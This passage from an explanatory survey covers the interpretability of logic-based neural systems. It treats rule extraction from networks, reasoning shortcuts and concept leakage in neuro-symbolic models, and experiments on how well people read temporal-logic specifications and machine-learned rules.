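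Tests of Neural Logic Networks help explain when readability reduces performance. Perreault and colleagues compared the networks with RRL, an earlier network that adds up the weighted results of many small rules, and with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and isn't designed to be readable. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

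| Data | Neural Logic Network | Rules | RRL | Rules | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 313.6 | 99.9 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 6.8 | 98.9 | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| MONK-2 | 79.2 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 101.0 | 87.9 |
| Balance scale | 57.5 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 691.6 | 66.9 |

In tic-tac-toe, the task is to tell whether X has won. The network learned exactly the eight winning lines, so it was readable with no loss of accuracy. RRL was also perfectly accurate, but it needed hundreds of rules.

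MONK-2 is an artificial problem where the answer is "yes" if exactly two of six features have a particular value. This is easy to say in English, but in DNF it takes 15 rules with six conditions each, and the network recovered about half of those rules. The balance scale problem asks which side of a scale will go down. People can solve it by multiplying weight by distance on each side, but a Neural Logic Network can express this only by listing the 625 possible cases.

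As with the "at least 10 of 20" neuron, how much is lost by making rules readable depends a great deal on whether the rule language suits the problem. "M of N" rules would shorten the answer to MONK-2, and a language with multiplication would shorten the answer to the scale problem. RRL does better on both problems partly because its last layer can add up weighted evidence, but that also makes its answers harder to read.

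A design meant to produce readable rules can also fail to do so. On census data about income, the Neural Logic Networks averaged 69 rules with about 23 conditions each, or more than 1,500 conditions in total.

Shorter rules don't always handle new kinds of case better. On a dataset of computer network attacks, a Neural Logic Network with 24 rules scored 99.7 on the training data, while an older method with 37 rules scored 95.9. When the test included types of attack that were missing from training, the older method scored 84.8 and the Neural Logic Network 81.4. This goes against NeuroRule's suggestion that shorter rules generalise better, although each of Perreault and colleagues' rules can express more than a rule from the older method.

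### From tables to language models

Most of this evidence comes from tables with named columns, such as patients' test results. Images are harder because pixels don't make useful atoms. For the bird photographs, a separate neural network first identified features such as wing colour. The formulas described only the step from those features to the species, so the first network remained a black box.

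Geng and colleagues applied their method directly to image networks. On small pictures of handwritten digits, the network was 97.6% accurate and the rules 89.4%. The rules averaged 1,637 alternatives per digit, and their accuracy fell to 83.4% when the rules described the hidden neurons in terms of pixels. For a much larger network that classifies photographs, the rules were 71.3% accurate and the network 76.1%, and the rules averaged 236 alternatives per class. Few people would call rule sets this large readable, even if each alternative is clear.

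Another test used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters that had been adapted to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules extracted from its last layer were 80.58% accurate, almost the same as the model's 80.59%. But the rules and the model could still disagree on almost 39% of the tweets if they never got the same tweet wrong.

The rules from the last layer also start after most of the model's computation is done, and rules from the first layer were only 39% accurate. To find out what the rules' atoms meant, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and watched which atoms became false. For sadness, the important words included "sad", "lost" and "depression". These words identified sad tweets better than a standard emotion dictionary, with an F1 score of 0.50 compared with 0.30. That score is still modest, so the word list probably leaves out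 much of what the hidden neurons detect.

DistilBERT is tiny by current standards. The open model whose neurons Tigges and colleagues described is about 530 times larger, and it writes text instead of choosing among four labels. Kodavanti and colleagues leave language models to future work. Other researchers write programs that imitate individual attention heads, which are small parts of language models. None of the methods here has produced a short set of rules that describes a whole large language model.

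Rules can still be useful when a language model supplies their inputs. *TELLER* (2024), a system for detecting fake news, uses Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to judge statements about a news item. A separate layer combines the judgments into DNF rules. One rule classifies an item as false if its background information is not "accurate and objective". A reader can see how this judgment led to the verdict, but not how Llama 2 reached the judgment.

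## Do the symbols in a formula mean what their names say?

A rule can match a classifier perfectly and still mislead people if its atoms have the wrong names. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs would have. In the best-known passage, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, McDermott says a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", because the researcher has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything.

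*Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive.

The same test works on a rule for a self-driving car:

stop if and only if (pedestrian or red light)

G3 if and only if (G1 or G2)

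The two formulas have the same logic. G1 entails G3 just as "pedestrian" entails "stop", and a proof checker would accept the same derivations for both. But a passenger who asked why the car had stopped would learn only that G1 was true. The second formula could equally describe a fire alarm that responds to smoke or heat.

MYCIN's atoms were fairly likely to mean what their names said, because doctors answered its questions and knew what "gram-negative" meant. In a car, a neural network has to work out from camera images whether "pedestrian" is true, and it may have learned to use the atom for something else.

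### Right decisions from the wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in systems with two parts. A neural network called the concept extractor turns the input into concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". A logic layer then applies human-written rules to those concepts to produce the final answer, or label, such as "stop".

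Labelling every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive, so the training data often record only whether the car should stop. Training then corrects the network when the car should have stopped but didn't, but not when the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, because the car stops either way.

| In the road | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Decision with either |
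|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | neither | neither | go |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| both | both | both | stop |

A network that swaps the two concepts satisfies the rule and makes the right decision in every row. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system satisfies its logical rules and predicts correctly even though its learned symbols have the wrong meanings. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the table already covers every combination.

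Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only want correct decisions under the same rules. They cause problems when someone uses the concepts for anything else. A car whose network confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops when a pedestrian steps into the road, but it gives a red light as its reason. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when it sees a pedestrian. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true would only show that it stops for red lights.

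Arithmetic allows more wrong readings. Suppose the network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and its only training examples are images of 4 and 5 labelled with their sum, 9, and images of 3 and 2 labelled 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit the examples, and 59 of them are wrong.

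### When are shortcuts possible?

Under some simplifying assumptions, researchers can count a task's shortcuts before training anything:

shortcuts = (mappings from true to learned concepts that give the right answer on all training data) − 1

In the traffic table, three combinations mean "stop". A sufficiently flexible network can map each of these to any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. Subtracting the correct one leaves 26 shortcuts.

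The rules affect this count most directly. If each combination of concepts leads to a different answer, correct answers require correct concepts. For two yes/no concepts with values 0 and 1, "twice the first plus the second" gives 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it allows no shortcuts, whereas "the first or the second" gives the same answer for three of the four combinations. d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that training on labelled data largely avoids the problem of arbitrary encoding maps, but people still have to choose rules that determine the intended meaning.

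Better training data can also remove shortcuts. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the digit task forces the network to read 5 correctly, and then 4, 3 and 2 as well, which rules out all 59 wrong readings.

The network's design also affects how many shortcuts are possible. Suppose the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads both bits together has 15 shortcuts. If it has to read each bit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Designers can also change the training objective, for example by requiring the network to redraw the image from its concepts. It then can't use one concept for both 3 and 5, but it can still swap the concepts for the two digits.

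Giving every kind of image a different name isn't enough either. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments of names satisfy both rules. Labeling the image of 1 still leaves two, because 0 and 3 can trade places. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a set of rules determines the names uniquely. The problem is coNP-complete, so the check may take too long for large sets of rules.

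### How often do networks take them?

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) compares how well systems predict final answers and concepts. DeepProbLog combines a neural network with probabilistic logic, and Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth. Both were trained only on final answers. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | DeepProbLog: answers | Concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: answers | Concepts |
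|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Computer-generated traffic scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

On the digit task, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but nearly all the digits wrong. Anyone who read its derivations would have seen valid arithmetic about digits that weren't in the picture. When the traffic test switched to the ambulance rules, DeepProbLog's score for answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62. A plain neural network's score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47.

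These figures show how bad the problem can get, but not how common it is. The benchmark's designers chose tasks that allow shortcuts, and in the digit task they restricted the training pairs to guarantee them. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often the problem occurs in real applications.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), Andolfi and Giunchiglia label one image of each digit and train the network to classify new images by their similarity to the labelled ones. On digit sums, this raised the concept accuracy of Logic Tensor Networks from 13% to 95%. Labelling every 4 and 9 in the training data, without the similarity method, left concept F1 at 0.22 or below for all three systems they tested.

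A few labels can help a lot in Sudoku because the rules alone don't determine which digit is which. They only require the symbols in a row, column or block to differ, so exchanging every 1 with every 2 leaves a valid board valid. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether four-by-four boards were valid. Two methods without labelled digits judged about 75% of boards correctly but read only 27% to 32% of the digits correctly, when guessing would give 25%. With one labelled image per digit, their own method read 98.6% of the digits correctly.

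Handwritten digits are unusually easy because images of the same digit look alike. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 concepts in each of 126 real driving images, a total of 2,646 yes/no labels, but concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. The results varied so much between runs that even this gain is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every possible combination of concepts.

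Training on several tasks with the same concepts can replace some of these labels. Suppose the digit network also has to predict whether the first digit is larger than the second. It can no longer read 3 and 2 as 1 and 4, but it can still read them as 4 and 1. Marconato and colleagues suggest pairing addition with multiplication instead. The network could then still swap 4 with 5, since neither operation depends on order and 5 + 4 is also 9 and 5 × 4 is also 20. Their claim that only the correct reading fits both training examples is therefore not quite right. Adding the comparison as a third task would rule out this swap. Each task needs its own labelled answers, and it is often unclear which natural task would remove the remaining shortcuts.

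People can sometimes add a rule instead. A rule that red and green lights are never on together would stop the car's network from calling a pedestrian a red light, as long as the data include pedestrians at green lights. This requires no labels, but nobody can add a rule to arithmetic without changing what addition is. In the experiments in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), extra knowledge about the concepts helped only when it resolved an ambiguity that the final answers left.

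If shortcuts remain, a system can at least signal which concepts are doubtful. The method in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several concept extractors and encourages them to find different solutions. One might classify a pedestrian correctly while another classifies it as a red light, so their averaged prediction is uncertain for both concepts. They would agree on green lights, because the rules prevent that concept from being confused with another.

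People can use this uncertainty to see where labels would be most useful. On a task with coloured shapes, the method reached over 90% concept accuracy after 50 label requests, while other ways of choosing what to label levelled off at about 75%. The method requires training five to ten networks instead of one.

A single ordinary network can't easily represent this kind of uncertainty, because it usually treats concepts as independent. Suppose the input shows the bits 1 and 0, but the network has only the information that they differ. It should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of 50% each. If it treats the bits as independent and gives each a 50% chance of being 1, it also gives "1, 1" a probability of 25%, even though the bits can't be equal. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a single model that can represent such dependencies and had better concept accuracy than its competitors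 on two tasks involving digits.

Renaming concepts after a network has learned them works if the network has only swapped their names, for example by consistently labelling 4 as "8" and 8 as "4". It fails if the network uses one concept for several things, because a new name can't separate them. DeepProbLog merged digits in this way when it solved the digit task with about half the available digits.

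All these remedies assume that people wrote the rules. When a system also learns its rules, many more shortcuts become possible, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. According to Marconato and colleagues, labelling the concepts in such a system may make them accurate but still leave the rules wrong.

### Concept leakage

A concept can pass every accuracy test and still carry information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose a bank's network reads an applicant's statements and outputs a number for "has a job", which counts as true above 0.5:

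| Applicant | Value of "has a job" |
|---|---|
| Has a job, favoured postcode | 0.9 |
| Has a job, other postcode | 0.7 |
| No job | 0.1 |

The concept is right for all three applicants. But if the next layer approves loans only when the value is above 0.8, the postcode determines which employed applicants get a loan. An explanation that mentions only the job would hide this. Researchers call this problem concept leakage. Training can cause it because the extra information may improve the final answers.

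Leakage is a particular concern for concept bottleneck models, networks that must predict named concepts before they predict an answer. Galván-López and colleagues note that these models remain prone to leakage when few concept labels are available.

The bank could test for leakage by rounding the value to 0 or 1 before passing it on. The next layer would then receive the same value for both employed applicants, so any change in its decisions would show that it had been using the decimals. Keeping the rounding permanently would stop leakage through the decimals, but the system would lose accuracy if the named concepts alone didn't contain enough information. Logic Explained Networks round the values when they extract a formula, so leaked information could be one reason a formula has low fidelity.

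A concept rounded to yes or no can still carry extra information. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the concept "red light" is "yes" for both red lights and pedestrians. Labelled images would reveal this error, but not the postcode in the bank's decimals.

### Naming the filters in an image network

Some rule extraction systems find useful atoms first and name them later. NeSyFOLD does this for image classifiers that use filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network slides across an image. It works roughly as follows:

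1. It records how strongly each filter in the network's last filter layer responds to each image, and uses a threshold to turn the response into "on" or "off".
2. A rule-learning program finds rules that predict the network's answer from these values, such as "bathroom if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off".
3. For each filter in the rules, it takes the images that produce the strongest responses and compares the areas where the filter responds with outlines of objects that people have labelled.
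4. It names the filter after the object or objects that overlap most with those areas.

A common measure of overlap divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover. If a filter responds in 100 squares of an image, a bathtub covers 80, and the two share 60, the overlap is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. The rule might then become "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed".

The new rule is much easier to read, but the evidence for its names is limited. The filter may also respond, less strongly, to sinks and white tiles. If those responses exceed the threshold, "bathtub" will be true of images without a bathtub. The procedure can only choose names that people used when they labelled the outlines, so a filter that detects shiny curved surfaces might be named "bathtub" for lack of a better option. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*,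 warn that a single neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, in which case any one name would be incomplete.

A fair test therefore needs images that weren't used to choose the name. They should include bathrooms without bathtubs, bathtubs outside bathrooms, and images that activate the filter only weakly. The test should measure two error rates, how often the filter is on when there is no bathtub and how often it is off when there is one.

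### What a check can establish

Names like these can be tested, so McDermott's complaint is not a good reason to distrust all named symbols. Labelled data can show whether "bathtub" is true when there is a bathtub. But Sawant and Krejčí point out that finding information inside a network doesn't explain how the network uses it. To learn that, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching off the filter and checking whether the network stops answering "bathroom".

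Intervening inside the network isn't enough by itself to show that the symbols mean what their names say. In the self-driving car example with swapped concepts, switching on "red light" makes the car stop, as the rule predicts, and so does switching on "pedestrian". Both tests succeed because they check only the rule, which is correct. To discover the swap, a researcher has to change the scene, perhaps by adding a pedestrian to an empty road, and see which concept comes on.

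Together, these checks can show that an atom responds to what its name describes and that the network uses it as the formula predicts, but only for the kinds of input the researcher tried. A network that recognises pedestrians in daylight may miss them at night, and the test images may leave it unclear whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

The result is also a success rate, while a derivation needs premises that are true in the case at hand. If a derivation uses three atoms that are each correct 95% of the time, with independent errors, all three will be correct only about 86% of the time.

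## Can people understand the formulas?

Even if every atom is accurately named, people can misread a formula. Experimenters can test for this by showing people a formula and asking what follows from it. In most of these experiments, the formulas are short and the atoms have clear meanings, so the mistakes come from misreading rather than from a bad translation or a misnamed symbol.

### Capture the flag

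Robotics researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read a specification and check what a robot will do. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this claim. Temporal logic adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". In signal temporal logic (STL), G[0,20] means "at every moment from 0 to 20" and F[0,20] means "at some moment from 0 to 20". The atoms are comparisons such as x < 3, where x might be a robot's position.

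Sixty-two adults took part. For each question, they saw a map for a game of capture the flag, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. They also saw an STL specification of the plans blue could follow. They had to choose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that fits it wins.
- It is invalid, because blue can follow it and still lose.
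- It is invalid, because no plan can fit it.

Suppose a specification requires blue to be at the flag at some moment before step 10 and at home at some moment between steps 10 and 20. Many plans that fit it will win, but a plan that runs into a red player on the way also fits, so the specification is invalid. Finding a winning plan is therefore little evidence that a specification is valid, and a reader has to look for a losing one.

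Participants received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then each judged 30 specifications, with extra pay for every correct answer. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33%, but half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Missing a failure is an especially serious mistake for anyone checking a robot, because the check is meant to find failures.

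The experiment also compared three formats: the raw formula, an indented English version and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Complexity made no significant difference either, although participants tended to make slightly more mistakes on more complex specifications. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, and most mobile robots would need longer ones.

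Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They were more confident when they were right, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. Three cited social science research to support their methods. None had anyone other than its authors interpret the specifications it produced.

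### Making people show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up experiment in which they tried to help people by making them construct examples. Fifty-five adults each judged ten specifications in a similar game. This time the only answers were valid and invalid, and the specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

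One group answered directly. The other two first had to draw paths on the map that fitted the specification, three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, the software rejected any path that broke the specification. The results below leave out people who gave up.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
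| Paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the overall average of 65% is less of an improvement on the earlier 45% than it appears.

Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification they were supposed to fit, so some people clearly misunderstood the specifications or ignored them. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that fitted it than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it could find winning plans, which may have distracted them from the losing ones.

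One participant had a better method: imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This is a search for a counterexample, which is also how a solver tests whether a set of features guarantees a network's output.

The follow-up did not clearly reproduce the tendency to approve bad specifications. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The bias may therefore depend on the set-up, such as how many answers people can choose from.

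### Mistakes by trained users

Most people in these two experiments had little or no training in formal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had such training. They began the project after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL without numerical time limits. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew LTL.

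The participants were students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL. Most of the researchers worked at least partly on formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems. Participants translated short formulas about coloured lights or a locomotive into English, and English sentences into formulas.

| Share of wrong answers | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
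|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many of these mistakes followed a pattern. "Red until Green", for instance, requires the green light to come on eventually. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 later students gave a translation that allowed red to stay on forever. Others thought that red had to go off when green came on, which the formula doesn't require.

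Another common mistake was to read a formula as if it began with "always" when it didn't. The formula "if Red, then Red three steps later" applies only to the first moment unless "always" is put in front, but readers often took it as a standing rule. People writing formulas also left out "always" when they needed it. Omitting the word is natural in English, where "if the light is red, stop" is a standing rule, but in a specification it makes the software check the rule only once.

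Even the word chosen for an operator can confuse people. The students' software used "after" to mean "in the next state", and some students misunderstood it. Their instructor later changed it to "next_state", which seemed to help.

The researchers misread about one formula in seven. They did far better than the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, but their task was easier. Translating "Red until Green" requires knowing what one operator means, whereas judging a specification for a game requires thinking about every plan it allows. Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a sequence of lights satisfied a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers, they found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though people still had more trouble recognising that a sequence broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

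An earlier study by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer shows a similar decline as the task requires more reasoning, so someone who knows what a formula's symbols mean may still be unable to say what it permits. According to Siu and colleagues, students on a course about the specification language Z were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

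### What slows readers down

The rules that researchers extract from neural networks usually have no temporal operators. They are more like the rules that Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* to test which kinds of complexity matter most. Those rules described which foods an alien would like or which medicines it needed, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Under one rule, roughly paraphrased, the alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

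Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or say whether the verdict on a recommendation would change if one fact about the alien changed. Across six experiments, 900 people signed up online, but the analysis covers only 367, mainly because others failed the practice questions. The results are therefore about people who had already shown they could use such rules.

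The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately and using their names | 7.9–13.0 seconds |
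| Repeating the conditions once more | 0.9–1.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed people down in both versions. Length had significant effects in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either. People also took longer to use a concept when it had its own name and definition than when it was written out in full wherever it occurred. This suggests that exact descriptions of networks may be hard to understand if they stay compact by naming every hidden neuron's output.

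None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. But people were less accurate, and usually slower, when asked whether changing a fact would change the verdict than when asked to work out a recommendation. A rejected borrower who has only the bank's formula and wants to know whether having a job would have made a difference faces this harder kind of question.

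Longer explanations can make people less accurate in other settings. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment on house prices by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people were worse at predicting a model's output when the explanation was longer or the model was a black box. Seeing a short model helped people predict its output, but that doesn't mean it would help them notice when the model was wrong. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or missing explanations avoided over-reliance but reduced trust.

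The form of a formula also matters. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested logical explanations for decisions in highway driving, emergency medicine and a finger-counting game. The subject matter, the size of the formula and the use of negated connectives all affected how well people understood it. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability were poor predictors of understanding.

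The effect of negation is hard to reduce to a rule for writing formulas. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* (2024) compared pairs of equivalent expressions. People took slightly longer to understand expressions of the form "not (income or job)" than "no income and no job", but there was no such difference between "not (income and job)" and "no income or no job". In the second capture-the-flag experiment, the specification that people found hardest (32% correct answers) contained a negation, but other specifications with negations were no harder than average.

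### Learning from rules that a program wrote

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experiment in which a program met Michie's ultra-strong criterion by teaching people what it had learned. The program's rules were in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The task involved a relation structured like "grandparent", which links two people through a third. Participants couldn't work out the relation from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition.

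This is good evidence that a learned formula can teach people something, but the formula was very short. With a helper relation for "parent", the whole definition of "grandparent" takes three lines:

- X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y.
- X is a parent of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y.

A separate experiment examined what makes such definitions easy to understand. It tested 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course. The students saw definitions of four family relations, each labelled only "p", and answered seven questions about which people in a family tree the relation linked. They also had to say what "p" meant. For some students, even "father" and "mother" had meaningless labels.

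| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the relation scored higher on all four definitions. Recognising it may not have caused the higher scores, since stronger students would probably do better at both tasks. But in an earlier trial, several computer science students wrote names for the relations on their question sheets before anyone asked them to, presumably because it made the questions easier.

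For the first three relations, students who got the name wrong still answered more than five of the seven questions correctly on average. They could apply a rule fairly well without knowing what it was about. Testing only whether people can apply a formula can therefore overestimate how well they understand it.

A definition's length was a poor guide to its difficulty here. Without the helper relation, "great-grandparent" takes eight lines, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, while "ancestor" takes four. But "ancestor" was much harder, because its definition refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. The helper relation shortens "great-grandparent" to three lines, but this brought only a marginal improvement, and only when the family relations had meaningless labels and students answered the questions before naming them.

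Adding a concept slowed people down in the alien experiments, whereas here it may have helped a little, possibly because everybody already knows what a parent is. The aliens' concepts were arbitrary combinations of conditions, so readers had to keep looking up or remembering what they meant. If so, naming hidden neurons will help readers only when the names correspond to something people already understand.

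### Explanations that make people worse

Machine-written rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had a program learn to win at noughts and crosses and tested whether its rules helped people. In three early trials the explanations had no consistent effect, partly because many adults already knew the game well. The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing territory on islands, with exactly the same winning patterns.

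The program's rules are about pairs. A player has a pair when two of their marks are in a line and the third square is empty. In terms of the original game, the rules are roughly as follows:

- **To win in one move**, complete a line.
- **To win in two**, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **To win in three**, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it and you can then use the two-move rule.

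The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online who had average scores on an initial test. All of them practised and saw the correct answers. Half also saw explanations based on the program's rules, in words and with highlighted boards. In a final test, everyone chose moves in similar positions.

The explanations made no difference when people could win in one move. When people needed two moves, those who had seen the explanations did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). When people needed three moves, those who had seen the explanations did worse (p = 0.005). The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit because its p-value is lower, which matters here because testing several kinds of position makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance.

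To explain this, Ai and colleagues propose that learning a set of rules is like searching through all the sets that one could build from the same parts. They estimate the number of possible sets as

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of rules, m is the number of patterns a rule can follow, p is the number of basic relations and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. For this game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, and four give about a million. The full three-move strategy takes seven rules, which gives about 34 billion.

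The researchers also asked people to describe their strategies in writing, and estimated from the answers that the online participants could take in about two rules and a group of university students about four. The three-move strategy exceeds both limits, so people probably learned only part of it and applied that part wrongly. The researchers also propose that, on simple tasks, a rule can't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem without it. This would explain why the one-move rule had no effect.

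These limits fit the results, but the researchers estimated and tested them in the same study. The student comparison also included only nine people, too few to confirm the effect. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) still presents the limits as conjectures. If they are even roughly right, many rule sets extracted from neural networks are too long for anyone to learn from, including some that look short compared with the networks they describe.

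### Does logic only need to serve experts?

A defender of logic could reply that formulas were never meant for lay readers. Most patients can't read an X-ray, so a doctor reads it and explains the result. Similarly, an engineer could study a formula from the bank's network and explain the rejection to the borrower in one clear sentence. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that existing methods for explaining logical conclusions are useful mainly to experts in logic.

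The defence works for software, because a proof checker doesn't get tired or stop at the first winning plan. The rules of capture the flag are exact, so a program could have judged the specifications in both experiments. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose exact rules so that they could mark the answers. In practice, someone who wants a robot to "watch out for nearby cyclists" may not be able to state that aim precisely enough for a program to check. A person then has to decide whether the specification permits anything they would object to.

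The results for experts are mixed. In the first capture-the-flag experiment, people who knew more about formal methods scored higher, although the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 who considered themselves familiar with the subject varied widely in accuracy. They were also very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Thirteen people is a small group. Siu and colleagues also point out that specialists rarely check specifications by hand, so the specialists may have lacked practice at this task. In the follow-up, familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale. Neither experiment can show how well an engineer would do after years of checking specifications for one kind of robot.

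Older studies of computer scientists trained in Z, by Rick Vinter and colleagues, suggest that such experience matters. According to Siu and colleagues, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Even trained people fell back on everyday habits of reasoning. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because it used the same words, even when the rule didn't apply.

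They were particularly likely to reason informally when a specification referred to real things. This seems to conflict with the family-tree experiment, where students did better if they recognised "grandparent". But in that experiment the definition matched what everyone already believes about grandparents, so relying on background knowledge gave the right answers. Meaningful names may make a formula easier to read, but if a network had learned a strange rule about jobs and loans, relying on background knowledge could lead an expert to read the sensible rule they expected instead of the actual one.

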